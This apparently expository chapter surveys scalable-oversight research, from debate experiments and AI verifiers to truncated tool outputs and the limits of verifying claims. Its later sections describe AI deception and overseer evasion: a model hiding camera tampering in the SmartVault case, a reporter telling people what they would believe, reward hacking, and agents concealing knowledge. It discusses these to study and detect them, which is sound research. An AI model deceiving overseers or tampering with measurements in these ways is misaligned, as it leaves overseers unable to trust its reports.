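*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw two possible answers to a question about a science-fiction story, but not the story itself. The debaters could read the story, argued for opposite answers and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

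Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

Judges also had to state how sure they were, and received a score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they questioned a single expert. In consultancies they were right about three times in four, but they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start.

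When GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 chose its quotations poorly, and when it acted as a dishonest consultant, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest humans.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported better results with the newer GPT-4-Turbo on the same kind of story.

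| Help given to the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the experts more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keep the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is good evidence for the central idea of debate, that an opponent protects the judge from a skilful liar.

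### Why a hidden story is a record

Although the judges in these experiments could not look up the answer, software could check every quotation against the story. The story determines what happened in it, and everyone involved accepted it, so it was an authoritative record in the same sense as the shop's order database. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to debates with verified evidence, because otherwise the dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

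*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, three of which came with an article hidden from the judge. On those three, debate helped all but the weakest of four model judges, though every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate had a smaller advantage on the six sets that had no hidden article.

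The sets without an article covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. On the text-only ones, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse. All these models are now very old, but in later tests on code and logic, described in the section on debate, a critic also helped only if it knew more than the judge.

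Kenton and colleagues also let the expert choose which answer to defend, as a model normally would. In consultancy, the expert's wrong choices convinced the judge about as much as the right ones. With an opponent, the judge noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected more right ones.

The judges in these experiments are like an overseer who has a reliable record but no time to read it. If Harlow had sent ten thousand emails, two agents could argue over what the emails contain while software checks each quotation. That could settle whether anyone at Harlow reported a flood, but it couldn't settle whether a flood happened.

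### Debates without a hidden text

The most relevant test with human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 507 people online to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and had no text hidden from the judges to quote.

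The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research. The true statement in that pair was that the policy restricted an existing market.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
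|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate on the same question and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. The other two changes could be due to chance. The researchers calculated the voting results from judgements they had already collected, rather than from separate experiments.

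Debate therefore improved people's answers, but 57.6% is still low. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which implies a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it isn't certain that these judges ended up doing better than chance. Some of the gain may also come from doubt, since a group that starts at 41% because many of its members believe something false will drift towards 50% if a debate merely makes them unsure. The debate group finished nine points above the consultancy group, but chance could produce that gap with groups of this size. The team also wrote the true and false statements itself and didn't have specialists check them.

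If a judge with accuracy a is as likely to accept a false claim as to reject a true one, a verdict of "true" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a ÷ (1 − a).

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdict multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no hidden text | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| Vote weighted by confidence, no hidden text | 65.3% | 1.9 |
| One person, hidden story, human debaters | 84% | 5.3 |
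| One person, hidden story, model debaters | 88% | 7.3 |

If an overseer puts the probability of a flood at 47%, a "flooded" verdict from the first of these judges should raise it to about 55%, and the same verdict from the last should raise it to about 87%.

Judges' confidence helps to identify the verdicts more likely to be right. In a study by Carro and colleagues, 75% of judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right, but these made up only 28% of all judgements. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups talked about a debate they had read and 62.2% afterwards. An overseer with several colleagues to consult should probably collect their verdicts and confidence ratings separately, and doesn't need to have them discuss the case.

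### Model judges and model panels

The AI judges in the same study had more relevant knowledge than the people did, probably because the facts were in their training data. They therefore had less to gain from a debate, and some became less accurate after one.

| Model judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
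| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. A single consultant also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Today's much stronger models may judge better, but there are also stronger debaters now.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge must revise a belief. This is somewhat encouraging for the warehouse, since no judge knows in advance what happened last night, but the debaters still need some information to give.

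The researchers also put model judges on panels and instructed some members to hold the true general belief and others the false one. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. On panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer (28%) than to abandon a right one (11%). Some of this may be role-play, because the models had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view. The results are still a reason not to ask copies of one model to discuss a claim until they agree.

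### Specialists as referees

Experts working alone did surprisingly badly at checking AI-written reports in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed research questions in their own specialty, had AI systems write reports on them, and then checked sentences from those reports against the published literature.

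A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests. Some were true statements with a clear source. The rest came from real reports, but the researchers had introduced an error, such as reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The specialists knew that there would be hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test sentences correctly.

The specialists' score is worse than it looks. About four in five of the test sentences were unsupported, so rejecting every sentence would have scored about 80%. They must have accepted many of the planted errors. Their trust was still reasonable, because only 27% of the other sentences in the final test collection were unsupported.

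The researchers then changed the specialists' job. In their protocol, called Audit-then-Score, an AI verifier checks every sentence and compares its verdict with the current label. If the two differ, the verifier submits its verdict with evidence, and the specialist weighs both sides and changes the label only if the verifier's case is stronger. The specialists knew that either side could be wrong, but not how good the verifier was.

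They went through three rounds of this, each with a stronger verifier. Their accuracy on the test sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the first audit:

| Specialist at first | AI verifier | Test sentences | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
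| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 sentences correctly and the verifier judged 104 correctly. Together they judged 115 correctly. In the 63 cases where only one of them was right, the specialists chose the correct answer 51 times (81%). Always siding with the verifier would have been correct in 40 of those cases.

People may therefore be much better at settling a dispute than at finding an error in a long report on their own. Refereeing also took less time: the unaided first pass used about two thirds of the experts' hours, and the three audits together used the rest.

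The main weakness, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the audit never corrected a mistake when the specialist and the verifier were both wrong. If they make the same mistake, there may be no dispute, and a person who looks only at disputes never sees the sentence again. Stronger verifiers reduced the problem in later rounds by finding errors that earlier ones had missed.

These specialists did far better than the people who read debates about mirror life. It may have helped that they knew the subject and could open the papers that the verifier cited. It may also have helped that the verifier objected only when it had reached a different verdict, so an objection was itself a sign that something might be wrong. In a debate, somebody always argues for the false answer, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that an argument was made. Nobody has tested which of these differences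 matters most.

An overseer could use the same division of labour at Harlow's. A second agent would check every factual statement in the purchasing agent's reports and raise only the ones it disputes, along with its evidence. The overseer would then compare a carrier's scan with a supplier's email, which is easier than reading forty plausible sentences and noticing that one is wrong. But the method needs evidence that bears on the dispute. Huang and colleagues note that their verifiers can check claims only against existing literature, so they can't help with claims it doesn't cover.

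### How much evidence is enough?

Judges can also read the same evidence correctly and disagree about whether it is sufficient. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, isolated this problem by giving every judge the same evidence and no way to search for more. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each claim came with at least eight passages, which mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

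The researchers compared three ways to spend more computing power on a claim: use a larger model, ask the same model five times and take a vote, or hold a "Tribunal". In the Tribunal, two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. Another model, the auditor, judges what each quotation establishes without knowing what the proposer said it showed. A quotation normally counts if the auditor and proposer read it the same way. The software derives the verdict from the quotations that count, or abstains if there are none.

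| Judge | Right, out of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of definite verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal of Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The smallest model was the best single judge. The larger Qwen model was slightly more reliable when it gave a definite verdict, but it answered "not enough information" about half the time. For example, one claim said two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The small model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The large one answered "not enough information" because the evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men.

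The large model arguably followed its instructions better, because the instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim. The result shows how much a judge's score can depend on an unstated standard of proof. This isn't evidence that larger models are worse judges in general, because the researchers developed the instructions with the small model and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

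A strict judge is safer when the evidence is missing. The researchers repeated the test but gave the judges only passages about other claims, so the judges should normally have declined to give a verdict. The small model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and the large one on 21. Many of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models had learned the answers in training or some passages happened to be relevant.

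The Tribunal of small models gave 38 definite verdicts in this test, even though each one had to rest on a genuine quotation. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet contained a passage about an unrelated statement from a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the passage as a refutation, the auditor agreed, and the software returned "refuted". An overseer might trust this verdict more than a bare guess because it came with a verified quotation, even though the quotation was irrelevant to the claim.

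More roles brought little benefit. When a definite verdict from the Tribunal replaced the small judge's, the pair was right on 195 claims, almost the same as the vote of five and at a similar cost. A Tribunal's result depended mainly on which model was the auditor, so the Tribunal was in effect a second judge with that model's tendencies. Using an auditor from another company didn't make its mistakes more independent. The large Qwen and Gemma judges were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

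The overseer should set the standard of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. Buying two days' worth of parts needs less evidence than cancelling Harlow's contract. The overseer should tell the judge which decision is at stake and what evidence would be enough, since the judge will otherwise apply its own standard.

### What the judge is not shown

Sometimes a good judge approves a false answer because the evidence is incomplete. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this problem in an AI research assistant that searches a historical archive for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When the assistant looked for documents from 1920, the search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772, but the tool fetched at most 20 and its output didn't show the limit.

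If a tool shows only the first 20 matching documents in an archive and doesn't say that there are more, an agent may tell the user that the archive holds exactly 20. A verifier that compares this answer with the tool's output will find that they match. Jeffries tested this by showing three AI verifiers the same false answers with two versions of the output, one that left out an important fact and one that stated it (for example, that the tool was showing the first 20 of 4,772 documents).

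Across the answers, the omitted detail was a limit on how much text the tool had searched, a limit on the number of results, or the fact that a page number was only an estimate. The verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 cases with the incomplete wording and rejected them in all 90 with the full wording.

The agents also made fewer unsupported claims when the output was complete.

| What the output left out | Unsupported answers, incomplete wording | Unsupported answers, full wording |
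|---|---|---|
| That it had searched only part of the text | 100% | 8% |
| That there were more results | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100% | 94% |

The last row is the exception. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and agents kept presenting a document number as a scan number even when it was labeled as a document number. Verifiers still accepted 47% of these false answers, down from 60%. Jeffries concludes that software should reject a number of the wrong type, because clearer wording isn't enough.

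These figures come from a stress test built around known faults in one system, so they don't show how common such faults are. The full wording also included instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the missing facts may not account for the whole effect.

In a further test, Jeffries separated the effect of the information a verifier had from the effect of the question it was asked. The test used 46 false answers that agents had written after reading incomplete output about searches and result counts. Verifiers judged each answer under four conditions, and the table shows the share of verdicts that accepted the false answer.

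| Question to the verifier | Tool's output only | Output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The first question is about the claim's basis, and the second is about whether its content is correct. Asking the verifiers about correctness did not help until they had the missing facts, and even then it helped only partly. They could recognise these false answers once they had the facts and were asked about the claim's basis instead.

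The same fault could easily affect a report about Harlow's. Suppose the purchasing agent searches the mail, finds nothing about a flood, and reports that the supplier has sent no email about one. The search covered only the 20 latest messages, but the results don't show that limit. A verifier would find that the report matches the results, and a signed receipt would preserve the same incomplete results. Before relying on the report, the overseer needs to know how many messages the search left out.

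## Which claims can no current method verify?

An overseer can fix a truncated mail search by rerunning it without the limit. Other claims remain undecided no matter how carefully anyone searches, and the reason determines whether more effort would help.

Some claims could be verified, but obtaining the evidence would take more time or money than the decision is worth. Others can't be verified even in principle, because the same evidence would exist whether the claim was true or false. For these, the same-records lemma rules out any sound verdict except "undecided". Many claims start in the first group and move to the second. For example, an inexpensive floor sensor installed the day before a flood would record the water, but if nobody installed one, that reading can't be obtained after the floor has dried.

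For most of these claims, a consistency check can suggest that the agent had no firm basis for its answer, but it can't show whether the answer is true.

### Events that nobody else saw

If a web search finds nothing about the stranger on the street in Philadelphia, that doesn't show whether the claim is true. Corroboration needs a second witness, and none has come forward. In a debate, one side could describe the stranger's coat and the other could say the description was invented, but the judge would have no way to tell who was right. An independent record might settle the matter, but nobody kept one.

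A detective can still go door to door and ask who was out that evening or has a doorbell camera. Until somebody has done that, the only obstacle is the effort required. If the stranger left no trace, the claim cannot be verified in principle, even if the only witness is perfectly honest.

### "Nothing else was sent"

Suppose the purchasing agent reports that it sent Harlow no other messages. As with the claim about the March emails, one exception would refute this, but only a complete independent record could confirm it. Even a mail gateway's log would miss messages the agent might have sent through a chat service that nobody thought to monitor. Zhao lists proof that no action bypassed every recorded path as out of reach.

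The claim "No such person exists" is even harder to verify, because no list covers everybody. A narrower claim, such as "Harlow Fasteners has no director called Martin Voss", is much easier to check because a company register lists the directors. Searches and corroboration help to the extent that the sources searched would have mentioned the person.

Debate suits these claims unusually well because the opponent wins by producing a single counterexample, which gives it a strong incentive to look for one. If a capable opponent with access to all the files finds none, that is some evidence that none exists.

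With enough resources, an overseer can check a claim against a complete list if one exists or somebody could make one. A claim that sets no limits on what must be checked can't be verified even in principle, so the overseer should ask the agent to restate it with limits, for example that no other email left the company's mail server on Tuesday.

### What someone meant or understood

A log can't show whether a manager read an agent's draft email before clicking "approve", because the entry is the same either way. Zhao also says that records can't verify compliance with some rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information, because somebody still has to judge whether a text identifies anyone.

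A search may find a statement of intent, but the statement usually comes from the person with the most reason to lie about their intent. Colleagues are better witnesses if they heard the plan before anything went wrong. A debate can show which intention better fits the person's conduct, but not prove which one the person had.

The obstacle to verifying a single act is therefore largely one of principle, but a habit can be tested, and the obstacle is mostly the resources that testing requires. The company can occasionally give the manager a faulty draft and count how many the manager rejects. A manager who catches 19 out of 20 probably reads most drafts, though the overseer still doesn't know whether the manager read the draft in question.

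Testers can investigate an AI model further, because they can put fresh copies of it in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. Anthropic could rerun the Philadelphia task with a page that says detectives read every tip, and see whether the model still submits the form. This would measure the model's tendencies, which matter more for retraining than its reasons for acting on one occasion.

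### What would have happened otherwise

No witness or record can confirm a claim about what would have happened, such as "If we had ordered from Harlow's competitor, the parts would have come on Monday," because the event never took place. Several models may agree on the claim only because they share the same assumptions. Consistency checks are more useful than usual here, since estimates of what would have happened must still obey the rules of probability.

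Searches and debate can reduce the claim to facts that somebody could check, such as whether the competitor had the parts in stock on Friday and whether its other customers in town got their deliveries on Monday. These facts can make the claim more or less likely, but they can't settle it for this order, even in principle.

The overseer can use an experiment to answer the more general question of how switching suppliers would affect the average delay. If the company sends each order to one of the two suppliers at random for six months, the difference in their average delays is a fair estimate of that effect. Cost is therefore the only obstacle to learning the average effect.

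### What has not happened yet, and what is already over

Nobody can verify on Tuesday that Harlow will deliver on Friday. On Friday anyone can, so a forecast becomes easier to check as time passes. The overseer should write down the claim, the deadline and the record that will settle it, and ask the agent for a probability. A common scoring rule is

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% costs the agent 0.04 if the parts arrive and 0.64 if they don't. One result says little about the agent, but after a few hundred forecasts the overseer can see whether about 80% of the events that it rated at 80% actually happened.

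Until Friday, the other methods can only improve the estimate. A search can find Harlow's past delays, several forecasters can give independent opinions, and debaters can challenge each other's assumptions. No method can verify the claim before the deadline, even in principle, though checking it afterwards usually takes little effort.

Acting on a forecast can make the forecast impossible to verify, because it becomes a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If the overseer cancels an order for parts because the agent predicted a delay, nobody will learn whether the parts would have arrived on time.

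Claims about temporary conditions become harder to verify as time passes. Anyone at the warehouse at six this morning could have checked whether the loading bay was under water. By noon, a search may find a rain gauge's readings and a passer-by may remember something, but debaters have no evidence to cite unless the water left a stain or a repair bill. An independent record works very well if recording had already started, but the cost of setting that up beforehand is an obstacle. Without such a record, the claim cannot be verified even in principle once the traces have gone.

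A simple precaution is to have software outside the agent's control save what the agent saw, such as a web page or a camera image, when the agent reports a condition that may not last. The overseer can then at least examine the same evidence later.

### Names that lead back to one source

Suppose Harlow offers to have the parts made by a subcontractor, Brightwell Coatings, and the agent reports that Brightwell is an established firm, based on a website, two directory listings and a page of customer praise. If all four came from Harlow, tracing them will show that they are really one source with an interest in the deal. That is useful to know, as it would have been for anyone checking on bixonimania, the invented eye disease. But the verdict on Brightwell is still "undecided", because a genuine new firm may also have nothing online except its own publicity.

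Asking several AI assistants adds nothing if they have read the same pages, but a debate can help if the opponent points out where the pages came from.

The obstacle here is nearly always the time and money that checking takes. A working factory has a landlord, an electricity supplier and customers, and most of them have no reason to lie for Harlow. The overseer can telephone a customer that Harlow didn't suggest, visit the factory or place a small order. An entry in the company register is weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody registered the name.

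| Type of claim | Search | Agreement between sources | Consistency check | Debate | Independent record | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event with no second witness | Fails | Fails | Tests basis only | Tests basis only | Works if one was running | Principle, if no trace is left |
| Absence or completeness | Helps where a mention was likely | Helps where a mention was likely | Tests basis only | Helps, since one counterexample refutes the claim | Works within its coverage | Cost if the claim has limits, otherwise principle |
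| Intention or understanding | Weak | Helps if people heard the plan beforehand | Helps with AI models | Helps a little | Shows the act only | Principle for one act, cost for a habit |
| What would have happened | Finds related facts | Weak | Finds contradictions | Finds related facts | Gives averages, after an experiment | Principle for one case, cost for the average |
| Future event | Improves the estimate | Improves the estimate | Finds contradictions | Improves the estimate | Settles it later | Principle until the deadline |
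| Passing condition | Helps if traces remain | Helps if others saw it | Tests basis only | Helps if traces remain | Works if already running | Cost before, principle after |
| Entity known from one interested source | Misleads unless traced | Exposes the shared origin | May mislead | Exposes the shared origin | Works | Cost |

### The diamond in the vault

All of these claims are hard to verify because people lack evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, in which an AI system has worked out the truth but its overseers can't find out what it knows. This knowledge is "latent" because it is hidden inside the system.

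"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. People would see a diamond in the predicted footage and approve the plan.

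For the model to predict that footage correctly, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues ask how developers could train it to report the tampering. The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part that answers questions using those calculations, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

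| What happens | Answer from a reporter of the truth | Answer from a reporter of what people would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | It is gone | It is there |

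Developers can't train on the last case, because nobody can label it correctly. The two reporters give the same answers to every question that people can check, and they receive the same reward, so checking those answers can't reveal which one the developers have built. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the second reporter scores higher because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues then look for methods of telling the two apart, and for ways each method could fail. Adding cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled them all. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, warns in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that repeatedly strengthening the measurements could work for a long time and then fail abruptly.

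Another idea is to have a person plan the tampering and label the result, since that person knows about a trick observers would miss. But a reporter could still pass by imitating an observer thorough enough to check for each of the hundred software flaws the person might have exploited.

Debate doesn't solve the problem either. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only make people better informed, and the reporter could then imitate better-informed people. The model may also have learned things in training that nobody could explain with a reasonable amount of effort.

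An agent that reports on warehouse floods could have the same fault. If its developers reward it whenever its reports match the floor sensors and the drivers' notes, it may learn to report floods, or it may learn to report whatever the sensors and drivers will record. The two produce different reports only when the records are wrong, for example because somebody has emptied a bucket over a sensor, and then the developers can't tell which report to reward.

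This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and they think the possibility of getting the wrong one is reason enough to worry.

### What researchers have tried since

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the argument as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The theorem applies to training that evaluates agents only by their behaviour and does not favour any agent over another that does equally well. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, such training may produce an agent that says what the evaluator would believe instead of what the agent itself believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every agent that performs optimally in all situations will behave this way.

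The theorem for a perfect evaluator shows that the risk exists, but not how large it is. It doesn't rule out looking inside the model, or finding training that favours honest agents for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have had some success in recovering correct answers from small models trained to give wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, the models accepted a sum under Bob's name if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained the probes only on Alice's questions. On Bob's questions, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference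 in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts. This fell to 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than the ones used for training.

So these models still represented the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes.

They also built an anomaly detector, which flags internal activity unlike the model's activity on trusted questions. It separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the researchers suspected that detectors were mostly noticing the absence of the name "Alice", so they used 16 names for each role. Detection became harder on most tasks, and no detector worked on every model and task. These tests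 still labelled false answers with a name, which a real agent won't do.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four collections of test cases. One consists of short computer programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements test whether the diamond is still there, but a program can interfere with them, for instance by making the vault's description always include a diamond. The researchers trained one detection method on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests tampering. Their techniques beat simple alternatives on most of the four collections but left considerable room for improvement.

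In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by examining the model's internals and by using its outputs alone. Finding a single word is much easier than finding an unknown fact about a warehouse, because the researchers know what kind of answer to look for.

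A different approach is to train models to report honestly on themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second persona that reviews the model's own answers. In a test model from Anthropic, it detected reward hacking with 96% accuracy, although its training included no examples of reward hacking.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and each prompt stated how much the reward favoured agreeing with the user. When test prompts described a completely strict evaluator, which the model had never seen in training, the model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same flawed rewards. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, and the method worked in six of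 them and failed in three. The model was small, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on questions that people can't answer.

Capable models may also already state most of what they believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many of a model's responses about a case to infer its underlying belief. For the best models, a single stated probability accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. Weak models' stated probabilities were much less informative. This is encouraging for ordinary questions, but the researchers inferred the beliefs from the models' own outputs, so a model that consistently concealed something could still score well.

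*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for concealment that compares an agent's words with its actions. Suppose the purchasing agent always puts the chance of a flood at 50%, but orders spare parts mainly on the nights when the warehouse floods. Its orders predict floods better than its stated probabilities do, so it is using information that those probabilities leave out. The test requires the overseer to eventually learn the truth in many cases.

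In all these experiments, the researchers could measure success only because they knew the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for the last row of the vault table, so nobody can measure success there.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped to avoid this difficulty by asking why the predicted footage shows a diamond. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes that a developer find the normal reason in cases without tampering, which is that the diamond stayed in the vault, and then test whether that reason still applies in a new case. A later update, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes this work as "mostly on the back burner" and reports that nobody has managed to turn the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

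The group has since concentrated on predicting a network's behaviour from its internal structure more efficiently than by running it on random examples. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director estimates a chance of about 10% that the group will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems broadly surpass people. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, or would at least have a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The theorem arguably provides that clear sense of the difficulty, four years after their target date.

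### Can an overseer check a sample instead?

An overseer might not need to verify every claim. Factories test a few bolts to judge a whole batch, and an overseer could similarly check a random sample of an agent's claims to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

The statistics are sound. If a share p of the claims is false, the probability that 300 random checks find no false claim is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

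If 1% of the claims are false, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. An overseer who finds none in 300 checks can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the claims are false.

But this applies only to claims that could have entered the sample. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 claims in a year and the overseer can check 7,000 of them. The result implies that at most about 70 of those 7,000 are false. It doesn't cover the other 3,000, so the overall share of false claims could be anywhere from zero to about 31%.

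The agent may not be as accurate on the other 3,000, for two reasons. A claim is often uncheckable because no document mentions its subject, in which case the agent had no document to consult either. Developers can also correct only the false claims they recognise, so training may have made the agent accurate only where somebody checks. The Alignment Research Center draws a similar distinction in its update. It accepts sampling as a way to learn about the natural world, but not about a trained model, because training has optimised the model to look good and possibly to fool people.

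Sampling can still estimate what share of the claims can't be checked, which an error rate alone would hide. If the overseer draws the 300 claims from all 10,000 and records the uncheckable ones as undecided, about 90 will be undecided.

The overseer can also pay for more expensive checks on a few claims where cost is the only obstacle, though no budget helps with claims that can't be verified even in principle. For example, someone could visit a random 20 of the warehouses that the agent reports as flooded, early enough to see the water and without the agent knowing which ones were chosen. If all 20 reports are true, the rate of false reports is below about 14% with 95% confidence. That guarantee is weak, but it covers claims that the cheaper checks didn't reach.

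### Acting on an undecided claim

An overseer with an undecided claim should first name the missing evidence, who could supply it and how soon. "We need a photograph of the loading bay from the carrier's driver by noon" is more useful than "unverified" because it gives somebody a task. Zhao's worksheet for the email claim lists the gaps that the firm can close, such as by having the mail gateway record which program sent each message. It separately lists what can't be established, such as what the approver intended, so that people don't pay for more logs that wouldn't help.

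Next, the overseer can check the agent's basis for a claim in its logs or receipts, which is often possible when checking the claim's content isn't. Labels stating each claim's basis make this quicker, but models don't always supply them. Basu found that about 92% of responses from Claude, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open models followed the instruction to add these labels. The software sensibly treats a response without labels as having no basis.

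The overseer must still decide what to do, and should prefer actions that somebody can undo or that cost little if the claim is false. Suppose that if the warehouse has flooded, the production line will stand still at a cost of $20,000 before anyone can confirm it, and that otherwise the parts will arrive in time. Buying enough parts elsewhere for two days costs an extra $2,000. The purchase is worthwhile on average if

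P(flood) × $20,000 > $2,000

which means that the probability of a flood must be above 10%. With the earlier figures, an agent that had read Harlow's mail raised it to 47%, so the overseer should buy the parts. If the agent had merely filled in a box on a form, the probability would still be 0.1%, and the overseer should wait. An overseer who can't estimate the probability exactly may still be confident that it is above or below 10%.

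Cancelling Harlow's contract would need much stronger evidence, because the company might not get the same terms again.

But small purchases can add up. If the overseer approves every $2,000 request that comes with an undecided claim, an agent that invents claims will get everything it asks for. The overseer should therefore cap total spending on undecided claims and check later how many proved true.

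The police can apply the same reasoning to an anonymous sighting. Asking the neighbours whether they saw anyone takes an afternoon and may produce the missing second witness, but arresting somebody who fits the description could do irreversible harm.
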